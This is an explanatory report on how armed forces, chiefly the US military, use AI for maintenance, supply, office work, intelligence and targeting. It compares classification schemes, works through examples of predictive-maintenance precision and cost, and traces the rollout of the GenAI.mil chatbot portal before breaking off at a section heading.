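# Where armed forces use AI: support work, intelligence and combat

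## The functions of an armed force and what counts as AI in use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks that would otherwise take human judgement, such as forecasting when an engine part will fail, drafting a memo, finding a vehicle in a satellite photograph or steering a missile. They also use it in everyday work like that of an airline or a ministry, including repairing aircraft, moving fuel, filling in forms and reading reports. Public debate about military AI focuses on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with nobody directing them.

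The fullest public record of how armed forces use AI comes from the United States, mainly from its Department of Defense (DoD). Most people call the department the Pentagon, after its headquarters, and since 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War.

Military uses of AI can be divided into five functions by what the software's output is for. Maintenance and supply keep equipment running and get fuel, ammunition and spare parts to the units that need them. AI usually produces a forecast here, and a mechanic or supply officer acts on it. Office work covers letters, budgets, contracts, personnel files and the regulations that govern them. Maintenance, supply and office work together are the support functions, or the back office. Intelligence analysis turns raw material such as drone video, intercepted calls and social media posts into statements about the world, such as that six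 trucks are standing at a particular crossroads. In targeting support, the software uses such statements to propose or rank targets, or to pair a target with a weapon, and a person approves the strike. In weapons, the fifth function, AI may steer the weapon, recognise a target or, in some designs, choose one.

Wargames, training simulators and cyber operations do not fit clearly into support work, intelligence or combat, and some products serve two of these functions.

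### Rival classifications

Officials and scholars divide military uses of AI in different ways. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, distinguishes warfighting from support and business operations in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Warfighting includes the analysis of intelligence and surveillance material, the merging of data into a shared picture of the battlefield, uncrewed vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons. Support and business operations include predicting maintenance needs, matching up financial transactions, vetting security clearances and analysing health screenings.

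RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, studied the US Department of Defense in 2019. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020) placed applications along a spectrum according to four factors: how far the user controls the surroundings, how much data and computing power is available, how quickly the system must respond, and how much harm a failure would cause. It did not classify them by who is fighting. Enterprise AI, such as software for payroll or health records, runs in controlled surroundings, with ample data and computing power and time to recover from mistakes. Operational AI, such as the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, has none of these advantages. Mission-support AI lies between the two and includes logistics planning and Project Maven, the US programme begun in 2017 to apply computer vision to military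 imagery. Tarraf drew the three categories as overlapping circles and warned that they have no neat boundaries.

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sorted its leading AI projects into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had explained the same three categories to reporters a month earlier, as Vincent (2025) reported in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale*. He said enterprise meant what any large organisation would do to make its workers more productive, and intelligence meant going through satellite material that nobody has time to look at. Warfighting meant "logistics, planning, modeling and simulation".

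| Function | GAO | Tarraf, for RAND | Department of War and Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and supply | Non-warfighting | Mission support (logistics planning) | Warfighting (logistics) |
| Office work | Non-warfighting | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Intelligence analysis | Warfighting | Mission support | Intelligence |
| Targeting support | Warfighting | No clear place | Warfighting |
| Weapons | Warfighting | Operational | Warfighting |

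Only office work and weapons stay in the same category across these schemes. GAO's definition of warfighting includes intelligence analysis and excludes forecasting repairs, while Michael's includes logistics and excludes intelligence. A claim that most military AI is, or is not, "for warfighting" therefore means little without a definition of warfighting. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) reports another division, between warfighting and enterprise functions, in which supply falls on both sides, as "force sustainment" under warfighting and "enterprise logistics" under enterprise.

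Targeting support is the hardest function to classify. It can be counted as intelligence because it draws on the same images and intercepts, often through the same models, and its output is only information on a screen. GAO combined targeting and intelligence when it described one strand of warfighting AI as recognising targets through intelligence and surveillance analysis. The Department of War instead listed a project for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" under warfighting. (The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.) *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, goes further. It argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring much targeting software under the rules for weapons.

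Diplomats also face the question of where to divide military tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Grand-Clément (2023) separated 18 "upstream" tasks in command, information management, logistics and training from the "downstream" tasks of selecting and engaging targets. She acknowledged that some upstream tasks have an indirect lethal effect, so her two categories divide a continuous process.

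*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) contains the division closest to the five functions, with intelligence processing and target nomination treated separately. It separates them mainly because of what people hand over to the software. An analyst who lets a program sort images has handed over some intellectual labour, but an officer who lets a program nominate targets may hand over the decision about who lives or dies. Wood and colleagues concede that both kinds of system can make the same mistake, and that only the significance of the output differs.

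That is reason enough to keep targeting support in its own category. It looks like desk work when it is classed as intelligence, and grouping it with weapons confuses it with machines that attack without anyone's approval, which are a different problem with different remedies.

### Kinds of AI

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance. GAO gives the example of a program that diagnoses aircraft malfunctions. The user enters information in a fixed format, and the program applies rules that maintenance professionals supplied to identify the cause. The same input always gives the same output, so a faulty rule is fairly easy to trace.

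Machine learning replaces the handwritten rules with examples. To build a submarine detector, developers gather and label many images of submarines, run a learning algorithm on them and check the results. Where the results are wrong, they adjust the algorithm or train it further. The finished model's predictions are never certain, and they are reliable only while conditions resemble those in the training data. GAO gives the example of predictive maintenance, in which a model uses sensor readings and repair records to forecast which part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. A model trained on vehicles in the desert may do badly on vehicles elsewhere.

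Computer vision is machine learning that finds and labels objects in images or video. How hard this is depends heavily on conditions. Tarraf contrasted recognising cats in web pictures at a desk in the Pentagon with recognising missile launchers in satellite imagery in real time during a battle. The two tasks look alike to a user but may need quite different engineering.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on enormous quantities of text and can draft, summarise, translate and answer questions. It builds an answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation. Wood and colleagues stress that nothing in this procedure ensures that the answer is true, which is why LLMs sometimes fabricate information, even when an organisation gives them only its own verified documents.

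Real products combine these techniques. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial intelligence platform in which computer vision tracks objects, language software reads text feeds, fixed rules trigger alerts, and users can ask questions in plain English. It isn't useful to ask whether such a platform "is AI", but the definition does determine whether weapons have used AI for a generation or only recently. Tarraf used a broad definition that counted Patriot and Aegis as operational AI, although engineers designed both decades before the present wave of machine learning. GAO used a narrower one, taking "AI" to mean machine learning unless it noted otherwise.

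### From laboratory to regular use

A military system passes through several stages and can stop at any of them. In research, a laboratory shows that a method can work. In a trial, a unit or test crew tries a prototype. At the purchase stage, the armed force has paid for a product, and at the availability stage, its personnel can open it. In regular use, ordinary personnel rely on it in their normal work. Only systems at this last stage are properly described as "in use".

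GAO describes the best-known gap between stages, the "valley of death" between laboratory and procurement. The offices that buy equipment want a more mature product than the research offices are willing to fund, so technology that worked in a demonstration goes unused. A demonstration can also make a program seem readier than it is. In December 2020 the US Air Force used an AI program aboard a U-2 spy plane to search for enemy launchers during a simulated strike. Developers had built it in 35 days, and officials told GAO that it would need significantly more training before it could work in real conditions.

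Some studies separate these stages. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished "advancement" (research, prototypes, testing) from "adoption" (procurement, fielding, doctrine). Even under this definition, a product can count as adopted while its intended users ignore it. Grand-Clément warned that her survey of what AI can do, now and up to 2035, concerns technical feasibility and not the level of adoption. People who quote the survey can easily omit this caveat.

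Press reports blur the stages partly because each stage leaves a different kind of record, and the easiest records to find are the least informative about daily work. A contract announcement shows a purchase, and a budget line may show only research. The Pentagon's first AI inventory listed 685 projects but left out work funded from operations and maintenance accounts, where the running costs of a working system would tend to appear. Secrecy adds to the problem, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer the likely uses of some classified systems.

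User counts are also hard to interpret. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, cited the 1.5 million figure as evidence of surging adoption but did not say whether a "user" works with the software every day or has logged in only once. This ambiguity may become harder to resolve. The Department of War has ordered measures of usage and mission impact for its AI projects and plans to base future funding mainly on them, which gives offices a reason to count users generously.

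### Degrees of human control

Software can inform a decision, propose one or carry one out. Advisory software supplies a forecast, label or summary, and a person decides what to do. Other software, such as targeting support, recommends a specific action for a person to approve or reject. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has selected, though it may find its own way to them. This category includes terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone or missile over the last stretch to the chosen target. An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon does so without a supervisor.

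In US policy, the important distinction is whether a weapon selects its own targets. DoD Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that that year's revision kept the definition and also covered semi-autonomous weapons. It also noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

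The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, although many people believe it does. The Department of Defense asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a looser test, because a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons who said in 2021 that policy demanded a human in the decision cycle, and says he was "simply wrong". The wording may soon change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

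The same scale applies to support work, where it attracts much less attention. A program that forecasts a shortage of tyres gives advice, and one that orders the tyres without human approval acts autonomously. Grand-Clément lists as an open question whether the demand for meaningful human control should extend to military tasks that officials regard as low-risk.

### One air strike, five functions

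In an invented example, sensors on a strike aircraft at an air base record a slight change in the vibration of a fuel pump. A machine-learning model compares the readings with old repair records and forecasts that the pump will fail within 20 flying hours. The pump still works, but a mechanic reads the forecast, decides to believe it and fits the last spare on the shelf.

The base now needs another pump, and an LLM drafts the supply order and the paragraph justifying it. A clerk notices that the draft cites the wrong contract, corrects it and sends the order. The aircraft is fit to fly the next morning.

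Meanwhile a drone has filmed a wood some distance away. Computer vision draws a box around an object under the trees and labels it a missile launcher, with a score of 0.87. An intelligence analyst compares the frame with last week's pictures and accepts the label. The launcher then appears in the command software, which combines the sighting with radio intercepts and the positions of friendly aircraft. The software moves the launcher to the top of a list and proposes this aircraft and a specific guided bomb. An officer checks the surroundings for civilians and approves the proposal.

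The pilot releases the bomb. Over the last few kilometres the enemy jams satellite navigation, and the bomb's camera and software match the scene below to a stored image of the launcher and steer the bomb towards it. The bomb is semi-autonomous because a person chose that launcher. If the commander had instead sent a loitering munition to circle over the wood and attack any launcher it recognised, it would have been an autonomous weapon, even with much the same recognition software.

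If the object under the trees was really a logging truck, the analyst had the best chance of noticing, because the officer and the pilot both worked from a map that already marked it as a launcher.

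## Maintenance and supply: forecasting failures and demand

In the invented air strike, mechanics removed the aircraft's fuel pump because a model forecast that it would soon fail. This is predictive maintenance, which tries to time each replacement to the condition of the individual part. Armed forces also use two older methods. Under reactive maintenance, mechanics wait until the pump breaks, which may happen far from any base with the right tools. Under preventive maintenance, they replace it after a fixed number of hours or months, even if it could have lasted longer.

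GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) is the main public study of how well predictive maintenance works in an armed force. It covers US ground vehicles, ships and aircraft, but not uncrewed systems or the F-35 fighter. GAO counts any use of condition monitoring or past records to anticipate repairs as predictive maintenance, and notes that this does not always require AI. Some of the savings the armed services report may therefore come from ordinary statistics. For example, an Army truck unit in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours of work in a year by adjusting the schedule for tasks such as oil changes.

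### From sensor reading to spare part

Forecasts draw on sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and pressure, and on repair records, which show what mechanics later found and replaced. *Predictive Maintenance Defined* (Stevenson, 2023) says that the monitoring system on the T901, a new engine for US Army helicopters, collects and analyses readings automatically. A model learns little from sensor readings until someone links them to failures. It also needs records from parts that kept working, to compare with those that failed.

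The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA*, a guide to the US Air Force's main maintenance software, distinguishes two methods of forecasting failures. The first uses the failure history of a type of part. Suppose that 60 out of 100 pumps are still working after 1,000 hours, and that six of those 60 fail in the next 20 hours. Any pump that has just reached 1,000 hours is then given a 10% chance of failing within 20 hours. The second method uses sensor data to assess each pump individually. If a pump's vibration rises further and further above the level a model predicts for a healthy pump, it is probably wearing out.

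Both methods can produce a score, and engineers must decide how high it has to be before a mechanic sees an alert. A low threshold catches more failing pumps but also flags more healthy ones. After an alert, the mechanic can inspect the pump, replace it at once or leave it alone.

An accounting rule can make it hard for a unit to replace a part before it fails. US military depots overhaul many expensive parts instead of buying new ones, so a unit normally has to hand in a broken part before it gets another. GAO found that the Air Force and Navy had arranged exceptions for their trial projects.

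### When a mostly wrong alert is worth acting on

Suppose an air force has 1,000 engines and 20 of them will fail soon. Its model flags 16 of the 20, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 engines. Mechanics therefore receive 65 alerts, of which 16, or about 25%, are correct. This share is called the precision of the alerts.

Three out of four alerts are false, even though the model catches 80% of the failures and clears 95% of the healthy engines, because healthy engines outnumber failing ones by 49 to one. Precision would be lower still if the engines were more reliable. If only 10 were about to fail and the error rates stayed the same, the model would raise eight correct alerts and about 50 false ones, and precision would drop to about 14%.

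Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such cases. The model is right about 947 of the 1,000 engines, but a program that never raised an alert would be right about 980. In April 2026 Lieutenant General William Swan of the US Marine Corps gave nearly 90% accuracy as a benchmark for useful forecasting tools, according to Gazzetta's *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες επιστρατεύουν την AI*, a Greek news report. The report adds that the system the Marines are developing has not been confirmed to reach that figure. Whether 90% would be impressive depends on what is being counted. One airline in GAO's study claims that more than 95% of its alerts are valid, which is a claim about precision, a much harder standard to meet than overall accuracy.

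Low precision can be good enough if inspections are cheap. Suppose an inspection costs $3,000, and an engine that fails without warning costs $50,000 more than one repaired in time. Inspecting all 65 flagged engines costs $195,000. If inspectors find all 16 faults, the air force saves $800,000, for a net gain of $605,000. Inspection pays whenever the precision multiplied by the saving per failure exceeds the cost of one inspection. Here the air force could spend up to about $12,300 per inspection without losing money.

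If mechanics instead replace the part at every alert without inspecting it, and each needless replacement wastes $30,000, the 49 false alerts cost $1.47 million, far more than the $800,000 saved. The air force would then do better with a higher threshold, which might catch only 12 of the failing engines but flag only 10 healthy ones.

| Threshold | Alerts | Correct alerts | Precision | Net result if mechanics inspect first | Net result if they replace at once |
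|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65 | 16 | 25% | $605,000 gain | $670,000 loss |
| High | 22 | 12 | 55% | $534,000 gain | $300,000 gain |

The best threshold therefore depends on how easily a mechanic can check an alert. Accepting many false alarms makes sense if a quick look can confirm the fault, but not if the mechanic has to remove the part to check it.

When lives are at stake, much lower precision is acceptable. If a failure would cost $2 million, a $3,000 inspection is worthwhile even if only about one alert in 650 is correct. Army officials told GAO about an Apache helicopter whose sensors detected a fault in the nose gearbox that might have caused the gearbox to fail within a few hours. The general in charge said early detection may have saved two lives and the aircraft.

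These calculations assume that mechanics take every alert equally seriously. In the US Navy's first shipboard demonstration, the crew did not act on the alerts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who acted on more alerts in a second demonstration. Officials from all four services told GAO that overworked mechanics hesitate to repair something that has not broken.

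### Twenty years of policy

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. In 2007 it told each armed service to put one office in charge, fund the work and start using the method wherever feasible and worthwhile. By 2022 the department was spending nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapon systems.

GAO found that the services had made limited progress until shortly before its report. They had fitted sensors to many aircraft and begun trials on trucks and a few destroyers, but they did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. GAO took the finding about replacing parts from the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022). The Army had fitted sensors to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, but some Army officials still considered predictive maintenance somewhat experimental.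 The Army had also named three lead offices and set up a steering committee of generals, but no single office had the authority and staff to implement the policy.

GAO also found that the services could not reliably tell whether predictive maintenance worked. They had encouraging examples but generally lacked measures designed to assess it. The Navy was the exception because it tracked the shares of its maintenance work that were reactive, preventive and predictive. For the F/A-18 fighter, it planned to cut the reactive share from 40% in fiscal year 2021 to 20% in 2025 and raise the predictive share from 21% to 47%. Meeting these targets would not by itself show that more aircraft could fly.

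GAO made 16 recommendations, four for each of the four services. As of its last status update, in January 2026, GAO had closed nine as implemented and left seven open.

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one office in charge | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Write an implementation plan | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Set measures and goals | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
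| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Closed | Open |

Three years after the report, the services had mostly settled who was responsible and what they planned to do, but only the Navy had met GAO's recommendations on measuring results. The Army expected to work on its measures in 2027. The Air Force had promised to finish its measures by December 2025 but had sent GAO no update by January, so it may have made progress that GAO had not yet confirmed.

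### PANDA and other fielded systems

The Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, or PANDA, has the best claim of any American system to be in regular use. The Air Force developed it with the software company C3 AI and made it the official system for predictive maintenance in 2023. Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit earns Air Force System of Record designation* reports that by then PANDA had spread to 16 aircraft types and "routinely generates over 30,000" recommendations and alerts. That year, DefenseScoop's *Operational AI in the U.S. Military* listed it among the few military AI applications that had moved beyond prototypes. The Air Force later raised the maximum value of C3 AI's contract from $100 million to $450 million, with work due to continue until October 2029, according to GovConWire's *Air Force Awards $450M Contract Modification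 to C3 AI for Predictive Analytics Platform*.

None of these figures shows how well PANDA forecasts. Hardin does not say over what period the 30,000 alerts arose, how many of them mechanics acted on or how many were correct. In 2022 the Air Force was producing monthly reports on how many parts personnel had removed because of forecasts, according to The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the right fit for predictive military maintenance?*, which draws on the Inspector General's audit. Those counts do not show how many of the removed parts were failing.

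There are also signs that units were not making full use of PANDA. In November 2023 an Air Force team finished a project to improve its use, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. The center says its predictive maintenance programme saves thousands of hours every year but does not explain how it calculated this. C3 AI, the vendor, says the system has the "potential" to increase aircraft availability by up to 25%, which is an estimate rather than a measured result.

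GAO collected more specific claims from the services, most of them about the years before PANDA became the official system:

| Equipment | Period | Result the service reported |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force: eight C-5 cargo aircraft | Under two years | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance eliminated, $1.2 million avoided |
| Air Force: ten B-1 bombers | Two years | $5 million saved |
| Army: Black Hawk helicopters | Six years | $215 million avoided, parts costs down 16% |
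| Army: about 2,500 trucks | Six years | $24 million avoided |
| Marine Corps: amphibious vehicles | 18 months | Downtime down 32%, maintenance hours down 69%, availability up 6% |
| Navy and Marine Corps: H-1 helicopters | Five fiscal years | $100 million avoided on gearboxes and other components |

Most of the money in this table is "cost avoidance", an estimate of what the service would otherwise have spent. It depends on a guess about which parts would have broken and how much damage they would have done. The C-5 figure works out at more than $14,000 per hour of maintenance, so labour can account for only a small part of it. In the Marine Corps trial, mechanics worked far fewer hours but availability rose only slightly, so a shortage of labour was probably not the main reason vehicles were out of action.

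Episodes in which the crews of F/A-18s and related jets suffered from lack of oxygen or changes in cabin pressure rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. The Navy introduced a predictive maintenance tool in 2019 and says the number then fell by about 80%. The fall is good evidence that something improved, but there was no comparison group of similar aircraft without the tool, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to forecasting. Army officials likewise told GAO that they could vouch for the benefits on their aircraft but lacked the data to prove cause and effect.

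A reported saving on maintenance may not mean that aircraft are ready to fly more often. The Army says predictive maintenance cut the cost of parts for its Chinook transport helicopters by 23%. Yet the current model, the CH-47F, missed its goal for the mission capable rate in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, according to *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), testimony to the Senate by a GAO director. The mission capable rate is the percentage of time an aircraft can fly at least one of its missions. Officials in the Chinook programme pointed to a shortage of depot mechanics. Across the Army and Air Force, 25 of 27 aircraft types missed their goals in fiscal 2024, 19 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

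Two decades of policy and a growing number of sensors have not been enough to fix low readiness, though readiness might have been even lower without predictive maintenance.

Newer projects are at an earlier stage. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* that in October 2026 the Army was testing AIAM, a program that lets soldiers look up repair instructions, record faults for a supervisor to check, contact civilian experts and search parts inventories. Nicholaus Saacks, an Army official, said in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026) that the aim was to relieve soldiers of "cognitive and administrative burden". These functions help after a fault has appeared, but they could also improve forecasting if they give the Army more complete fault records. The Marine Corps also chose a company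 in October 2026 to develop predictive tools for its aircraft, but Gazzetta reports that the cost and timetable have not been announced.

Evidence from other countries is much thinner. Shephard's *How deepening AI usage can boost efficiency and maximise effects for forces* describes HercFusion, predictive software from the American manufacturer Lockheed Martin. It can reportedly analyse data from more than 600 sensors on an aircraft and forecast failures early enough for mechanics to put spares in place. Shephard also describes how software from the company Whitespace helped Britain's Ministry of Defence move procurement decisions from spreadsheets to AI. Neither example includes a measured effect on readiness, so both are weaker evidence than the imperfect American figures.

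### Forecasting demand, placing stock and planning transport

Supply officers need to know how many pumps the whole force will use, where to keep them and how to move them. According to GAO, the US services set stock levels based on how many items they plan to maintain, when they will do it, how often each part has needed replacing and engineers' estimates. A spare can take from days to years to arrive.

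Suppose a base uses two pumps a month on average and a new delivery takes two months. It will need four pumps on average while it waits, but the actual number will vary. If pumps fail independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k failures as m^k × e^(−m) / k!, where m is the average number of failures. A base that stocks four pumps has a 37% chance of needing more before the delivery arrives. With seven in stock, the chance falls to 5%.

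Machine learning can replace the fixed average of two a month with a forecast based on planned flying hours, the age of the aircraft and recent alerts. If sensors show that six pumps are wearing out, a supply officer can order replacements before the mechanics ask for them. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center lists positioning parts in advance as one of the benefits of its predictive programme, and the Marine Corps hopes for something similar from its new project.

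Planners must also decide where to keep the stock. Four bases like this one would need seven pumps each, or 28 in total, to keep each base's risk of running out at 5%. A central depot could serve all four with 23 pumps and a slightly lower risk, because high demand at one base often coincides with low demand at another. However, aircraft would then have to wait for pumps to arrive from the depot. A commander may accept that delay for a costly part that rarely fails, but not for a cheap one that grounds an aircraft.

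Transport planning assigns loads to vehicles, routes and departure times to meet these needs. The number of possible plans grows very quickly as stops are added, and a truck with ten stops can visit them in more than 3.6 million different orders. Optimisation software searches for a good plan within limits such as weight, fuel and deadlines. It may use machine learning to estimate travel times or demand, but the search itself does not require it. If the demand forecast is wrong, even a plan with excellent routes and schedules will deliver the wrong supplies.

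There is less public evidence of AI in supply than in maintenance. The Maven Smart System, command software better known for targeting, also has uses in logistics and in tracking munitions stocks. Monument, a more specialised Pentagon tool, assesses which problems do most to keep weapon systems out of action. *JUST IN: Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that Patrick Kelleher, the official responsible for materiel readiness, said in May 2026 that Monument helps officials calculate how much readiness they would gain by spending money on a particular set of parts. The Pentagon was also developing a tool to find suppliers for those parts.

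Monument mainly helps with budget decisions. Kelleher gave no figures on whether the gains it forecast had occurred. He said the department did not have enough workers for its planned repairs, a problem that better purchasing cannot solve.

### Poor records, new conditions and empty shelves

Many forecasts fail because the data never reaches the model. Army ground units told GAO that they lacked enough portable computers to copy data from their vehicles. The Navy increased some sensor readings from one an hour to one a second, but its ships had limited bandwidth for sending data ashore.

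Records can also be wrong. Army officials said that pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training requirements, which makes scheduled maintenance come too early. Rounding up could also distort failure predictions. If pumps in one squadron fail after 950 actual hours but the log records 1,000, a model trained on that log will warn too late in a squadron that records its hours accurately.

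More than three years after making PANDA its official system, the Air Force is still organising its data. In September 2026 the command that oversees much of its maintenance issued a plan to adopt AI in four phases. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* says that in the first phase the command will spend about six months cataloguing its data, AI projects, skills and gaps in oversight.

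A model trained on accurate records may still miss failures when vehicles move to different conditions. If it is trained only on desert vehicles, it learns the signs of clogged filters and overheating engines. If the army then sends its trucks to a cold, wet coast, salt corrodes brake lines and batteries fail on winter mornings, but the model rates the trucks as healthy because their engines stay cool. Engineers can retrain it on local repair records, but those records will build up only as trucks break down. Until there are enough of them, regular inspections would be safer than relying on the absence of alerts.

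War changes conditions more abruptly. If the base with seven pumps triples its flying and failures rise in proportion, it will need 12 pumps on average while it waits for a delivery, and the chance of running out rises from 5% to 91%. If flying stays the same but attacks on the roads double the delivery time, the chance rises to 55%. Combat damage would add demand that a model of ordinary wear cannot forecast.

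Exercises could provide some of the missing experience. But Maurer reports that the US military services and US Indo-Pacific Command had not ensured that their exercises and wargames in the region included objectives for maintenance and repair.

Finally, a correct forecast is of little use without a spare part. The Air Force chose certain components of its KC-135 refuelling tanker for predictive maintenance because it had enough spares, but three years later it had none left. Replacing parts before they fail can increase short-term demand, and a unit that orders early takes a spare from stock before it has a broken part to send for overhaul. Air Force officials have since told GAO of critical parts shortages on both the KC-135 and the newer KC-46A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Tanker Fleet Struggling with Readiness due to Parts Shortage*.

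The Air Force's 2026 budget includes nearly $2 billion for initial spares and repairs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Challenges to Aircraft Readiness*. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the F-35's mission capable rate has fallen since fiscal year 2021, when it was 67%. Air Force Times' *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system* gives GAO's latest figure as 44%, although the head of the programme, Masiello, puts the rate at 56%. He told Congress that the support system could sustain about 700 to 800 aircraft, but the fleet had grown to more than 1,300. Better failure forecasts might help the programme decide which parts to buy first, but mechanics would still have to wait for manufacturers and depots to supply them.

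## Office work: chatbots, drafting and administration

In the invented air strike, an LLM drafted the supply order and a clerk corrected it, which is typical office work. Armed forces produce a great deal of such writing, from travel claims to reports for parliaments. Most of the public evidence about AI in this work concerns GenAI.mil, the portal through which the US Department of Defense has offered its staff commercial LLMs since December 2025.

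### From prompt to checked draft

Suppose a sergeant wants to recommend a mechanic for a medal. She types a prompt (the instruction to the model) asking for a one-page citation and pastes in her notes on the mechanic's work. The software may search a collection of documents for relevant passages, such as the current rules on awards, and add them to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes a draft from the combined text, sometimes with markers showing which passage supports which sentence. The sergeant reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

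The search may return an old version of the rules, and the draft will then follow that version. Even with the right version, the model may write that 400 hours of labour were saved when the figure in her notes is 40. A marker beside the rule would not help her catch that mistake, because the number came from her notes, so she has to compare the draft with them line by line.

The accuracy of a chatbot's answers depends heavily on which documents it searches. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* explains that the Pentagon's earlier chatbots searched collections that staff had built locally or shared within a group. GenAI.mil's first model, Google's Gemini, also appeared to draw by default on stored copies of web pages. The Pentagon praised this as a protection against fabricated answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. But a defence official told DefenseScoop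 that it was "catastrophic for accuracy", since unchecked web material could end up in documents that need verifiable sources.

A stored web page is a better basis for an answer than nothing, but a much worse one than the regulation itself. Users can switch the feature off, though the official doubted that the average user would know to look for the setting.

The US Army took the narrower approach with Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for recruiters. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that it searches only approved descriptions of Army procedures and systems. A recruiter can ask which waiver an applicant needs, or how to process it, without searching the manuals or interrupting a senior colleague.

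Classification limits what users may type into a chatbot. GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret and still needs specific safeguards (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). The department has accredited the platform's models at Impact Level 5, its cloud-security standard for such material. A planner can therefore use GenAI.mil to draft a sensitive training schedule, but not to summarise a secret war plan.

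The Pentagon intends to raise this limit. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports plans to put advanced models on the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict information even further. But labels on individual documents may not be enough. A vendor's representative quoted by MeriTalk said a model could combine maintenance, supply and deployment records to work out which units are weakest, even if no single document contained that information.

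### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's public release, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to look for safe uses of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. The armed services meanwhile acquired their own tools. The best known were NIPRGPT, which the Air Force offered on the Pentagon's unclassified network; the Army's CamoGPT; and Ask Sage, a commercial product. Each service had its own rules, and disputes over data ownership and purchasing slowed the services down. In late 2024 the Pentagon announced it would close the task force.

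The Pentagon changed course in the summer of 2025, when it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It opened its GenAI.mil platform on 9 December with Gemini as the only model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to log in and make the platform part of their daily work. The message "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on staff computers, and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in his office wondered whether they had been hacked.

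By early February 2026, every military branch except the Coast Guard had made GenAI.mil its preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy made it mandatory and the Air Force began retiring its older chatbot, NIPRGPT, but the Army let its personnel keep their older tools. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, though its staff could reportedly access GenAI.mil too.

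Staff got access to new models months after they were announced. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* covered the department's agreement with OpenAI in February and described xAI's Grok as already part of the platform. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that staff could use neither until 31 August. The department had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products off national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal. Claude was still not on the platform when the other two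 models became available.

### Office agents

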